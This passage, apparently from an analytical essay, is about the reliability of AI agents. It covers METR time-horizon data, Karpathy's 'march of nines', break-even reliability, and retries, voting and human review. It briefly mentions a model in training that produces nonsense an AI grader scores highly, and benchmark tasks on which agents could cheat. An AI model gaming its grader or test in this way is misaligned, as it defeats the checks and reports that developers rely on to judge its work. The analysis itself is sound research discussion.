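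If spending stopped growing, progress would probably slow, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take longer. How much longer depends on how much of the trend comes from bigger budgets rather than better methods and cheaper computing. METR's time horizons don't separate these causes.

Developers can also lengthen time horizons by letting a model use more compute on each task, in which case customers pay for some of the improvement each time they run the agent. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably doesn't explain most of the recent gains. A reader of the piece proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons do. Even if it doesn't, spending on training is still growing.

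### Does the curve keep its shape?

The doubling time is the more robust part of the calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the time per nine of reliability.

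It is less clear whether horizons are growing exponentially. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four patterns of growth fitted the scores about equally well, including one faster than exponential and one that levels off. Each additional nine of reliability would take less time than the last if growth is faster than exponential, but progress toward further nines would eventually stop if horizons level off.

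The slope is the hardest part to pin down. Ord notes that Hamilton's k changed little as models improved over the years. A March 2026 note by METR on its modelling choices offers similar evidence. When METR predicted results on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fit, a curve with one slope for all models did best. But the slopes METR fits to individual models have not stayed the same:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99% horizon on the same log-logistic curve | Months per nine |
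|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 38 seconds | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 29 seconds | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 10 | 19 seconds | 20 |

The last two columns extend METR's curves to 99% success and use the 3.6-month doubling time throughout. Taken literally, the curves imply that the 50% horizon grew twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 while the 99% horizon halved.

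Some of this change comes from METR's methods. The task suite grew between the first two measurements and the third, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. Only the Opus 4.6 row includes the correction. Correcting the other two rows would steepen their curves and enlarge the contrast. Adjusting for noise in the task lengths would shrink it, because noise tends to make the 80% horizon look too short and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too long. METR's rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's ratio from ten to six, or about 15 months per nine.

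A more important cause is that models occasionally fail very short tasks that should be trivial, where the log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested the effect by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. On the new curve, its 99% horizon is between about four and six minutes instead of 19 seconds, and gaining a nine of reliability takes 12 or 13 months instead of 20.

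If the model failed because the short tasks were broken or the grader was wrong, the longer horizon is the better estimate. If the failures were real, the shorter one is better, because discarding the failures removes the evidence needed to estimate a 99% horizon. METR had removed or repaired dozens of tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, usually because a description was confusing, the agent could easily cheat, or the scoring had errors, so both explanations are plausible.

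Real failures on trivial tasks would also undermine the calculation. One of METR's alternative models caps success at 99.5%, however short the task. An agent with this ceiling can never have more than 2.3 nines, however long its 50% horizon. METR did not choose the figure carefully, and based it loosely on research showing that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. The curves without a ceiling assume that as agents become less likely to fail at ten-hour tasks, they also become less likely to fail at ten-second ones. A model that sometimes misreads plain instructions may not improve in this way.

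Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. METR's curve gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the statistical reanalysis gave it about 0.8 minutes. The reanalysis figure is lower because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty and the hardest ones pull down the average. People who work with METR replied that its curve already includes this variation, since it is fitted to all attempts at all tasks. One of them, a statistician, had built a model similar to the reanalysis's, but it roughly doubled METR's 80% horizons for the leading AI systems. The statistician thought the results differed because the reanalysis treats guessed task lengths like measured ones. Since careful analysts of the same data disagree this much at 80%, a 99% horizon calculated from that data could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

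### Agents and people at the same task length

A fixed success rate may also be the wrong standard, because people fail at METR's tasks too. According to Ord, the people METR timed succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12. If their hazard rate were constant, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord's essay gives this figure as 6.25%, which understates the contrast. In Hamilton's fit, k is about 0.37 for people, well below the 0.6 for agents, so people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

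One proposal is therefore to compare agents with people at each task length, and to define an agent's horizon as the length beyond which people are more reliable. With Hamilton's values of k and 50% horizons of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 90 minutes for people, GPT-5 is more reliable than these people on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months up to late 2025, far faster than 50% horizons did.

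The comparison depends on the quality of the human results, which METR collected mainly to time the tasks. The people it hired had little incentive to persist, and many failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Extended to a 99% success rate, their curve gives a horizon of about 0.06 seconds, which is far too short to describe what a skilled engineer can do reliably. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, crossed the human curve at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Assuming that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks moved the crossing point to 36 minutes.

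## Karpathy's 2025 argument that every nine takes the same work, and the replies

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that making AI agents work properly would take about a decade. Others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI every day and found them extremely impressive, but he didn't think they could do the job of an employee or an intern.

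When Patel asked why self-driving had taken so long, Karpathy described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he counted four more after it. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three, with more still to go.

Karpathy's distrust of demonstrations goes back to an early ride in one of Google's self-driving cars, half an hour around Palo Alto with "zero intervention" (Electrek, 2025). *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records how he summarized the lesson in a June 2025 talk: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the programming language Python, "any" is true if at least one item in a list is true, and "all" is true only if every item is. A system with a 90% chance of handling each of ten independent cases will almost certainly handle at least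 one, which is enough for a presenter who can choose the case, but it has only a 35% chance of handling all ten.

Karpathy limited the argument to work in which failure has serious consequences. He exempted much of "vibe coding", his term for letting a model write software and not reading the code. But he put production software in the same class as cars, because one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded".

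### Tesla's earlier talk of nines

Tesla had made a similar argument ten years earlier. In December 2015, the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled a hacker who had built a self-driving car on his own. Tesla replied in *Correction to article* (2015) that such a system might work as a limited demonstration on a known stretch of road, and that the company had a similar one two years before. It called 99% correctness relatively easy and 99.9999%, "where it ultimately needs to be", vastly more difficult.

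Five days later, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported the two-year forecast by Tesla's chief executive. Going from 99% to 99.9999% adds four nines, so a two-year schedule allows six months for each. By Karpathy's account, the team later needed 20 to 30 months per nine.

Musk repeated the idea. Highways Magazine's *A ‘massive effort’ is needed to achieve ‘99.9999%’ safety said Elon Musk* (2019) also reported his plan for a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. In April 2020 he told investors that Tesla would have all the functions of full self-driving by the end of the year, and that improving their reliability would then be "still another step". He thought robotaxis could be operating in some places in 2021, according to Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q1 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020).

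The phrase appears in Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020). Musk said on the July call that after the next big software change there would be "a long March of Nines", with "a massive amount of work" for each order of magnitude of reliability. Karpathy was running the team at the time, so either man may have used the phrase first. Musk's claim is weaker than Karpathy's, because he said that each nine takes a lot of work but not that each takes the same amount.

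Knowing about the nines didn't make Musk's forecasts more cautious. On the July call he was very confident of complete functionality by December because his own car could almost take him from home to work without intervention. The same kind of evidence had misled Karpathy in Palo Alto. Tesla's small robotaxi pilot began five years later. A forecaster has to know how long each nine takes and how many remain to get a date from the march of nines.

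It was also unclear how many nines remained. Tesla's 2015 figure of six nines had no unit. Musk later tweeted a target of eight nines per mile of city driving, or one injury in 100 million miles, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla “trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles”*. Americans suffer about 77 reported injuries over that distance, so the target is nearly two nines better than the average human driver.

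### The claim as a formula

Let W be the work done so far and c the work that one nine takes. If c is constant, the failure rate is

ε = 10^(−W/c)

After c units of work the system fails 10% of the time, and after 2c it fails 1% of the time. The derivative shows what the claim assumes:

dε/dW = −(ln 10/c) ε ≈ −2.3 ε/c

Each unit of work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If each nine takes c units, n nines take nc units, so a demonstration at 90% reliability, or one nine, is a fifth of the work needed to reach five nines.

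Karpathy's claim is optimistic compared with the engineering records, though people usually hear it as pessimistic. Under his formula, reaching five nines takes five times as much work as reaching one, whereas on a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5 it takes 100 million times as much testing.

Karpathy's evidence was his own experience at Tesla, and he was unsure how many nines the company had gained ("maybe three nines or two nines. I don't know what it is"). He didn't say what counted as a failure, whether the nines were per mile or per drive, or how he measured work. Even an exact total would not show that each nine took the same work. If Tesla gained two nines in five years, it may have spent two and a half years on each, or one year on the first and four on the second.

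Years are also a poor measure of work at a company whose resources are growing. On the April 2020 call, Musk said that Tesla's cars were collecting data from over a million intersections a month and would soon reach a billion. If total exposure had grown a thousandfold, that growth alone would have added one and a half nines on a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5. Most of the improvement Karpathy saw could therefore have happened on a curve where every nine takes a hundred times the exposure of the last.

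Karpathy told Patel that his estimate of ten years for agents came from intuition, after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". The estimate is consistent with a pace of two or three nines in five years, at which the four nines after a 90% demonstration would take between seven and ten years.

### What the remaining failures have in common

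Suppose that an agent fails on one task in ten, and its developers raise its success rate to 99% by fixing nine kinds of failure that each occur once in 100 tasks. The number of fixes needed to add another nine, reaching 99.9%, depends on what causes the remaining failures. If they come mostly from nine other kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 tasks, the developers need nine more fixes, the same number as before. If they come mostly from 90 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 tasks, the developers need 90 fixes, ten times as many. If nearly all of them come from one weakness, such as losing track of instructions during long tasks, a single improvement may be enough. IBM's fault records fall between the first two cases, since the second nine took about twice as many repairs as the first.

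The work can grow without limit if new faults never stop appearing. Karpathy gave Patel an example from training, where developers sometimes use one language model to grade another's answers. The model in training eventually produces nonsense, such as "dhdhdhdh", that the grader scores highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that fixing such cases one at a time won't work because "there will always be another one".

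Growing budgets can hide a rising cost per nine, and cheaper computing can offset part of the increase. In *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a January 2026 calculation by Karpathy. Training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a nine that takes ten times as much computing as the last would cost the same two and a half years later. The comparison uses one small model and a set of benchmark scores, and engineers' salaries have not fallen in the same way.

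The work per nine falls only if one improvement removes many kinds of failure at once. More capable general models sometimes do this by making whole parts of a product unnecessary. Karpathy once built an app called MenuGen that took a photograph of a restaurant menu and generated a picture of each dish. Wang reports that AI sped up the coding, but the gains vanished soon after the app ran on Karpathy's own computer, when he had to connect it to the web services that a public app needs. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy later saw that a user could give the photograph to Google's Gemini and get back the same menu with the dishes drawn on it, and he decided that his app "shouldn't exist". The work of connecting its parts had become unnecessary. However, a wrong picture on a menu does little harm, and the story includes no failure rate.

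### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that self-driving cars are a good guide to agents. Much of the time spent on self-driving, he said, went into building robust perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic down another road. Language models now have those abilities, so moving an agent into a new occupation might resemble moving a finished car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

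Karpathy was "not 100% sure" he agreed. He accepted that language models are more general than driving software, and that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in some ways because it doesn't emerge from general training. But he thought the models were still fallible and had many gaps, and that nobody knew how much they provided without extra work.

Waymo's experience supports his caution on this point. Patel's example of a person waving cars along resembles the situation behind the company's November 2026 recall over police hand signals. The car in the collision that led to the recall could interpret the signals well enough to follow them at first, but it lacked the later nines of reliability in that situation.

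Patel then argued on economic grounds that another robotaxi requires another vehicle, while another copy of an agent requires only computing time. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical and said he expected much faster adoption. Patel also pointed out that a car has to react quickly, which limits the size of its model, and guessed that such models had tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but expected that serving knowledge work to huge numbers of people would create its own speed constraints.

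Copying an agent multiplies its mistakes as well as its work. Patel said a human driver makes one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. Those figures imply 57,000 miles a year, several times what a typical American drives, but his further point doesn't depend on them. He argued that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of human activity in much less time. A person who drives for an hour a day spends about 2,600 hours at the wheel in seven years. One agent running day and night works that long in 15 weeks, and 100 copies do it in little more than a day. If the copies fail as rarely per hour as the driver does, their owner still sees about one failure a day. Karpathy added that software engineering is in some ways a harder problem than driving, because driving is only one of thousands of things that people do.

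He also expected law, insurance and public opinion to cause delays unrelated to error rates. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for agents.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz first objected to the idea that self-driving is unfinished. He wrote that Waymo "works great" and can keep adding nines and cutting costs while it carries passengers. He and Karpathy mostly agree about the cars, but Karpathy had said self-driving would be finished when people no longer need a driver's license.

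Waymo's service has grown more slowly than Mowshowitz expected. He compared self-driving to an exponential that most people had not yet noticed, and cited forecasts of about 500,000 rides a week by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Waymo was providing a little over 500,000 rides a week.

His main disagreement was about speed. A decade "seems like an eternity", he wrote, because investment has grown enormously and AI is already speeding up AI research, so the years from 2025 to 2035 should not resemble the ten before them. This argument is compatible with a constant cost per nine. If the rate of work stays fixed and the first nine takes two years, five nines take ten. If the rate doubles every two years, the time to reach n nines is

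t = 2 log2(n + 1)

years, and five nines take 5.2. A reader can accept everything Karpathy said about the work and still reject his decade.

### Coding agents after December 2025

Karpathy's own experience soon cast doubt on the decade timeline. In October 2025 he had just finished nanochat, a small version of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, and had found coding agents "net unhelpful" on it. They kept misreading his program because he had deliberately avoided the standard methods they had seen across the internet. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He attached "a number of asterisks" to this claim, but said the agents could now get through large, long tasks. Willison reproduces both the October and February statements.

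An agent can suddenly become useful even if its reliability improves gradually. Suppose that an agent is worth using only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. An improvement from 88% to 92% makes it worth using, but is a gain of only 0.18 nines, or about two months of progress if each nine takes a year.

Karpathy had already suggested why AI might improve faster at programming than at other work. In November 2025 he argued that a model can learn a task extremely well if it can practice by making many attempts, starting again after each one, and having a program score them. In April 2026 he used this to explain why people disagreed so much about AI. He said OpenAI's free voice mode would fumble simple questions while its best paid coding model spent an hour coherently restructuring a whole code base. He added that code gets more of the developers' attention because it has automatic tests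 and is worth a lot to businesses. If he is right, c is much smaller for work that a program can grade, and no single value of c applies to agents in general.

Automatic tests also mean that little is lost when an agent fails while it is working. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, adapted a system of Karpathy's in which an agent runs experiments by itself. Lütke applied it to Liquid, a widely used program for generating web pages. After about 120 experiments the agent had made Liquid 53% faster at its main task. The project had 974 tests to catch changes that broke something, so an experiment that failed them wasted little more than computing time.

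By June 2026, writing about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Karpathy described working software as something that "increasingly comes out on a tap". But Dubach quotes him complaining of bloat, copied passages and brittle abstractions in the code: "it works, but it's just really gross". Brittle code can pass its tests at delivery and break when someone later changes the program, so a success rate measured at delivery would miss some failures. Karpathy doesn't withdraw his claim about nines in any of these statements, or give a failure rate for production software.

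### The reliability at which an agent pays

How many nines a use needs depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose that a success brings a benefit V, a failure costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. With nobody checking its work, the average gain per task is

pV − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L/(V + L)

For V = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. In nines, the threshold is log10(1 + L/V), so once the loss from a failure (L) is much larger than the gain from a success (V), each tenfold increase in L/V adds one nine. The examples in the table use invented figures.

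| Use | L/V | Break-even reliability | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code suggestion that saves ten seconds if right and wastes five if wrong | 0.5 | 33% | 0.2 |
| A draft that saves ten minutes if right and takes 100 to repair if wrong | 10 | 91% | 1.0 |
| An order worth $10 that costs $1,000 if it goes wrong | 100 | 99% | 2.0 |
| A $100 change to a live system, where a failure costs $10 million | 100,000 | 99.999% | 5.0 |

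The first row helps explain why coding assistants spread years before agents that work unattended. Early assistants suggested the next few lines, and a programmer who saw a bad suggestion lost a few seconds and kept typing. A bad change by an agent could affect many files, and the programmer had to find it before undoing it. Mowshowitz notes that Karpathy kept using autocomplete while he built nanochat, even though he found the agents unhelpful.

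A reviewer lowers the threshold for larger pieces of work. If checking costs r per task and catches a share d of the failures before they do any damage, the agent pays when

p > ((1 − d)L + r)/(V + (1 − d)L)

For the order in the table, with a check that costs $2, the agent needs to succeed only 60% of the time if the check catches 99% of failures, but 93% of the time if it catches 90%. Programmers are unusually well placed to catch and correct an agent's mistakes, because they can read a change, run the tests and restore the old version if something breaks. Mistakes are harder to correct when an agent sends a payment or deletes customer records.

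An agent can also be worth using when it is less reliable than the person it replaces, if it costs less. If the person succeeds with probability q and the agent saves s per task, the agent is the better choice when its success probability p exceeds q − s/(V + L). For the same order, if the person succeeds 99.5% of the time and the agent saves $3, the agent needs to succeed 99.2% of the time. The acceptable gap in reliability shrinks as failure gets more expensive, and for the $10 million change, saving $3 justifies almost no gap.

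L is the hardest quantity to estimate because it is an average over all failures, and a few of them can dominate it. If an agent's failures cost $50 each, except that one in 1,000 leaks a database and costs $10 million, the average failure costs about $10,000, nearly all of it from the leaks. If a success is worth $100, the break-even reliability is 99%, compared with 33% without the leaks. A company could run such an agent for months, see only the $50 failures and conclude that the agent was well above the threshold. The company may also leave out costs to other people, such as the customers whose data leaked.

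Combining the threshold with Karpathy's formula gives the work needed to make an agent pay without supervision:

W = c log10(1 + L/V)

If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same work, then when a failure on the order costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the two extra nines needed take only as much work as the first two. On a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5, adding those two nines takes 10,000 times the testing.

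## Retries, voting and checking as ways to add nines

A developer can make a system more reliable than the model inside it by running the model more than once per task. The system can check each answer and try again if the check fails, or collect several answers and compare them. Retries and votes cost the company money every time someone uses the product, whereas it pays for an improvement to the model only once.

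### Retrying until a checker accepts

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that a checker catches a share c of the failures and accepts all correct work. An attempt passes the check if it is correct, which has probability p, or if it is wrong and the checker misses the error, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The system retries until an answer passes, so its final answer is correct with probability

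p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p and c both at 0.9, this is 0.9/0.91, or 98.9%. The system makes 1/0.91 attempts per task on average, so it gains almost a full nine by making about 10% more attempts and running the checks.

More retries will not add another nine, because the system already retries until something passes. The remaining failures are the ones the checker missed. If the checker catches 99% of failures instead of 90%, final success rises to 99.9%. The model's nines and the checker's nines roughly add together, so with the same model, each further nine requires a checker that misses a tenth as many failures.

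The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to succeed on every task. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. The checker rejects most of the wrong answers, but the system keeps producing new ones until the checker accepts one, after ten attempts on average, so the final success rate is still 90%. If the system instead hands the task to a person after three rejections, it delivers a wrong answer on 2.7% of tasks and hands over another 7.3%.

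Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They used each problem's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran the programs that passed through a much larger set of hidden tests. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if attempts were free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem.

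Proof checkers are the main exception. A program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof does not accept a wrong one, so c is 1 and a system can retry for as long as its owner will pay. Most work has no such checker, and a better check usually takes more work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts about company accounts. It caught 32% of them when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine, enough to check every line. In the experiment's accounting, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If 99% of drafts were free of errors, the reviewer would spend 27 minutes per draft to save an average of six minutes.

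### Voting until one answer leads by k

A system without a checker can ask the model the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse. The same ratio holds for every such pair, and the chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

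1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the results are:

| Required lead k | Failure rate | Nines | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Raising the required lead by one vote cuts failures about ninefold and takes about 1.25 more votes, or about 1.3 votes per nine. Karpathy inferred from experience that each nine takes a constant amount of work, but here the constant number of votes per nine follows from assuming that errors are independent.

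The price of a nine depends heavily on the model. Once the failure rate is low, each nine takes about

1 / ((2p − 1) log10(p/(1 − p)))

votes. That is half a vote for a model that is right 99% of the time, 4.2 votes at 75% and 28 at 60%. At 50% voting achieves nothing, and below 50% it makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so voting usually counts them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five attempts raised scores on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by only two percentage points.

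### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this voting rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models that write out the whole solution by themselves usually manage five or six disks, and their success rate drops to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves.

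The system made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every vote on every move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). It accepted an answer once that answer led by three votes, then passed the new positions to the next call. It completed the puzzle without an error.

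The model's failure rate was on the order of one in 1,000 per move, so a single pass through the puzzle would contain about 1,000 errors. If errors are independent, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes cuts the rate to about one in a million and gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Going from two to three adds about a million calls, for a total of at least 3.1 million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and at this failure rate a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps.

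Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves and projecting the cost of the full run. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they considered, by thousands of dollars. The higher-priced reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer in a fixed format, and a short prompt can hold all the information needed to find it. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the system as executing a known plan in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and use the puzzle to test whether a system can keep errors from accumulating.

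Splitting the work into single moves was essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% reliability per move, two calls would almost never agree on the whole sequence, and by the paper's cost formula the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let the model decide how to split a task. With enough votes, it solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

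Errors on the puzzle were close to independent. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models' failures on a variant of the puzzle were consistent with small random errors accumulating. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 moves twice in testing, they found no move that the model got wrong both times. But in the full run, move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In sample answers, the model twice mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The two answers described the resulting positions differently, so the system counted them separately, which split the vote for the wrong move.

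### Errors that models share

Voting removes random errors but not errors the model makes nearly every time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on most questions, but on one question in 100 it almost always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes instead of one cuts the overall failure rate from 10.9% to 1.1%. A lead of four votes brings it to 1.0%, and a larger lead won't reduce it below that.

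In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this limit with 13 models and up to 30 attempts per question. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, single attempts were right 34% of the time, while at least one of 30 attempts was right on 54% of the problems. Voting closed almost none of that gap, because it converges on the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which lowered their scores.

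Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli measured r at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes and an unlimited number worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. That is one nine instead of four. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement with that majority.

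Voting did no better on legal questions, which have clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Choosing among models' answers cannot fix a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. A system that chooses among these models' answers, by voting or any other method, therefore cannot score above 94.8%, or 1.3 nines. The corresponding failure rates were 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions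 without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure reflects only 17 problems that every model failed, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Shared errors weaken checkers as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so separately at rates a and b, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it at a rate of

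ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two checkers each miss 10% of failures independently, both miss only 1%, so the second adds a full nine. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.26, both miss 3.3%, and the second adds about half a nine. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family, using readings of the models' internal activity. But choosing models from different families only reduced how often both accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the models' individual error rates mattered more.

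*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. As models improve, voting between them may therefore remove a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### Tasks that are hard to split and actions that are hard to undo

Many tasks don't divide as neatly as the Towers of Hanoi. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a study in which dividing a strictly sequential planning task among several agents cut performance by 39% to 70%. The paper attributes the drop to each agent passing on only a summary of what it knows, so that the next has to reconstruct the rest. The Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential, but each call needs only the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. An agent halfway through repairing a large program may depend on dozens of things it has read, and it can't be sure which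 of them the next agent will need.

Retrying also requires that a failed attempt do no harm. An agent can discard a bad draft, but it can't take back an email or be certain of recovering a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't undo consequences outside the system. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the agent propose a payment and running the votes and checks before sending it, but this doesn't help with mistakes that become visible only after the action.

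### Human reviewers

Companies often have a person check an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarizes a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only an agent's finished output does not reliably catch errors.

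Experiments support this concern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that made a test fail. When defective code passed the available tests, they often missed the problem but felt highly confident, usually because they ran general checks that could not have revealed it. Showing people more about the agent's work may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

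Experts miss errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 scientific peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors planted in a paper, or 29%. If a checker caught failures at that rate, retries would raise a system's reliability from 90% to only about 93%, a gain of 0.14 nines.

Reviewers' time is limited, so a system also has to send them the right cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A system that asks for help only when it is unsure, as Waymo's cars do with remote assistance, still has to recognize its own mistakes.

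People may also check less carefully as an agent improves. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Suppose an agent improves from 90% to 99% reliability, but its reviewer now catches only half of its failures instead of 90%. If caught failures are retried, the final failure rate falls from 1.1% to 0.5%, so the agent's gain of one nine adds only a third of a nine to the system.

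## Running the same task many times, from 2024 to 2026

With retries or voting, a model runs several times to produce one answer. Researchers also repeat tasks to find out how often an agent would fail when a user runs it only once.

### τ-bench and pass^k

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues released τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model plays the customer, following a description hidden from the agent. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that refunds the wrong amount fails even if it was polite to the customer.

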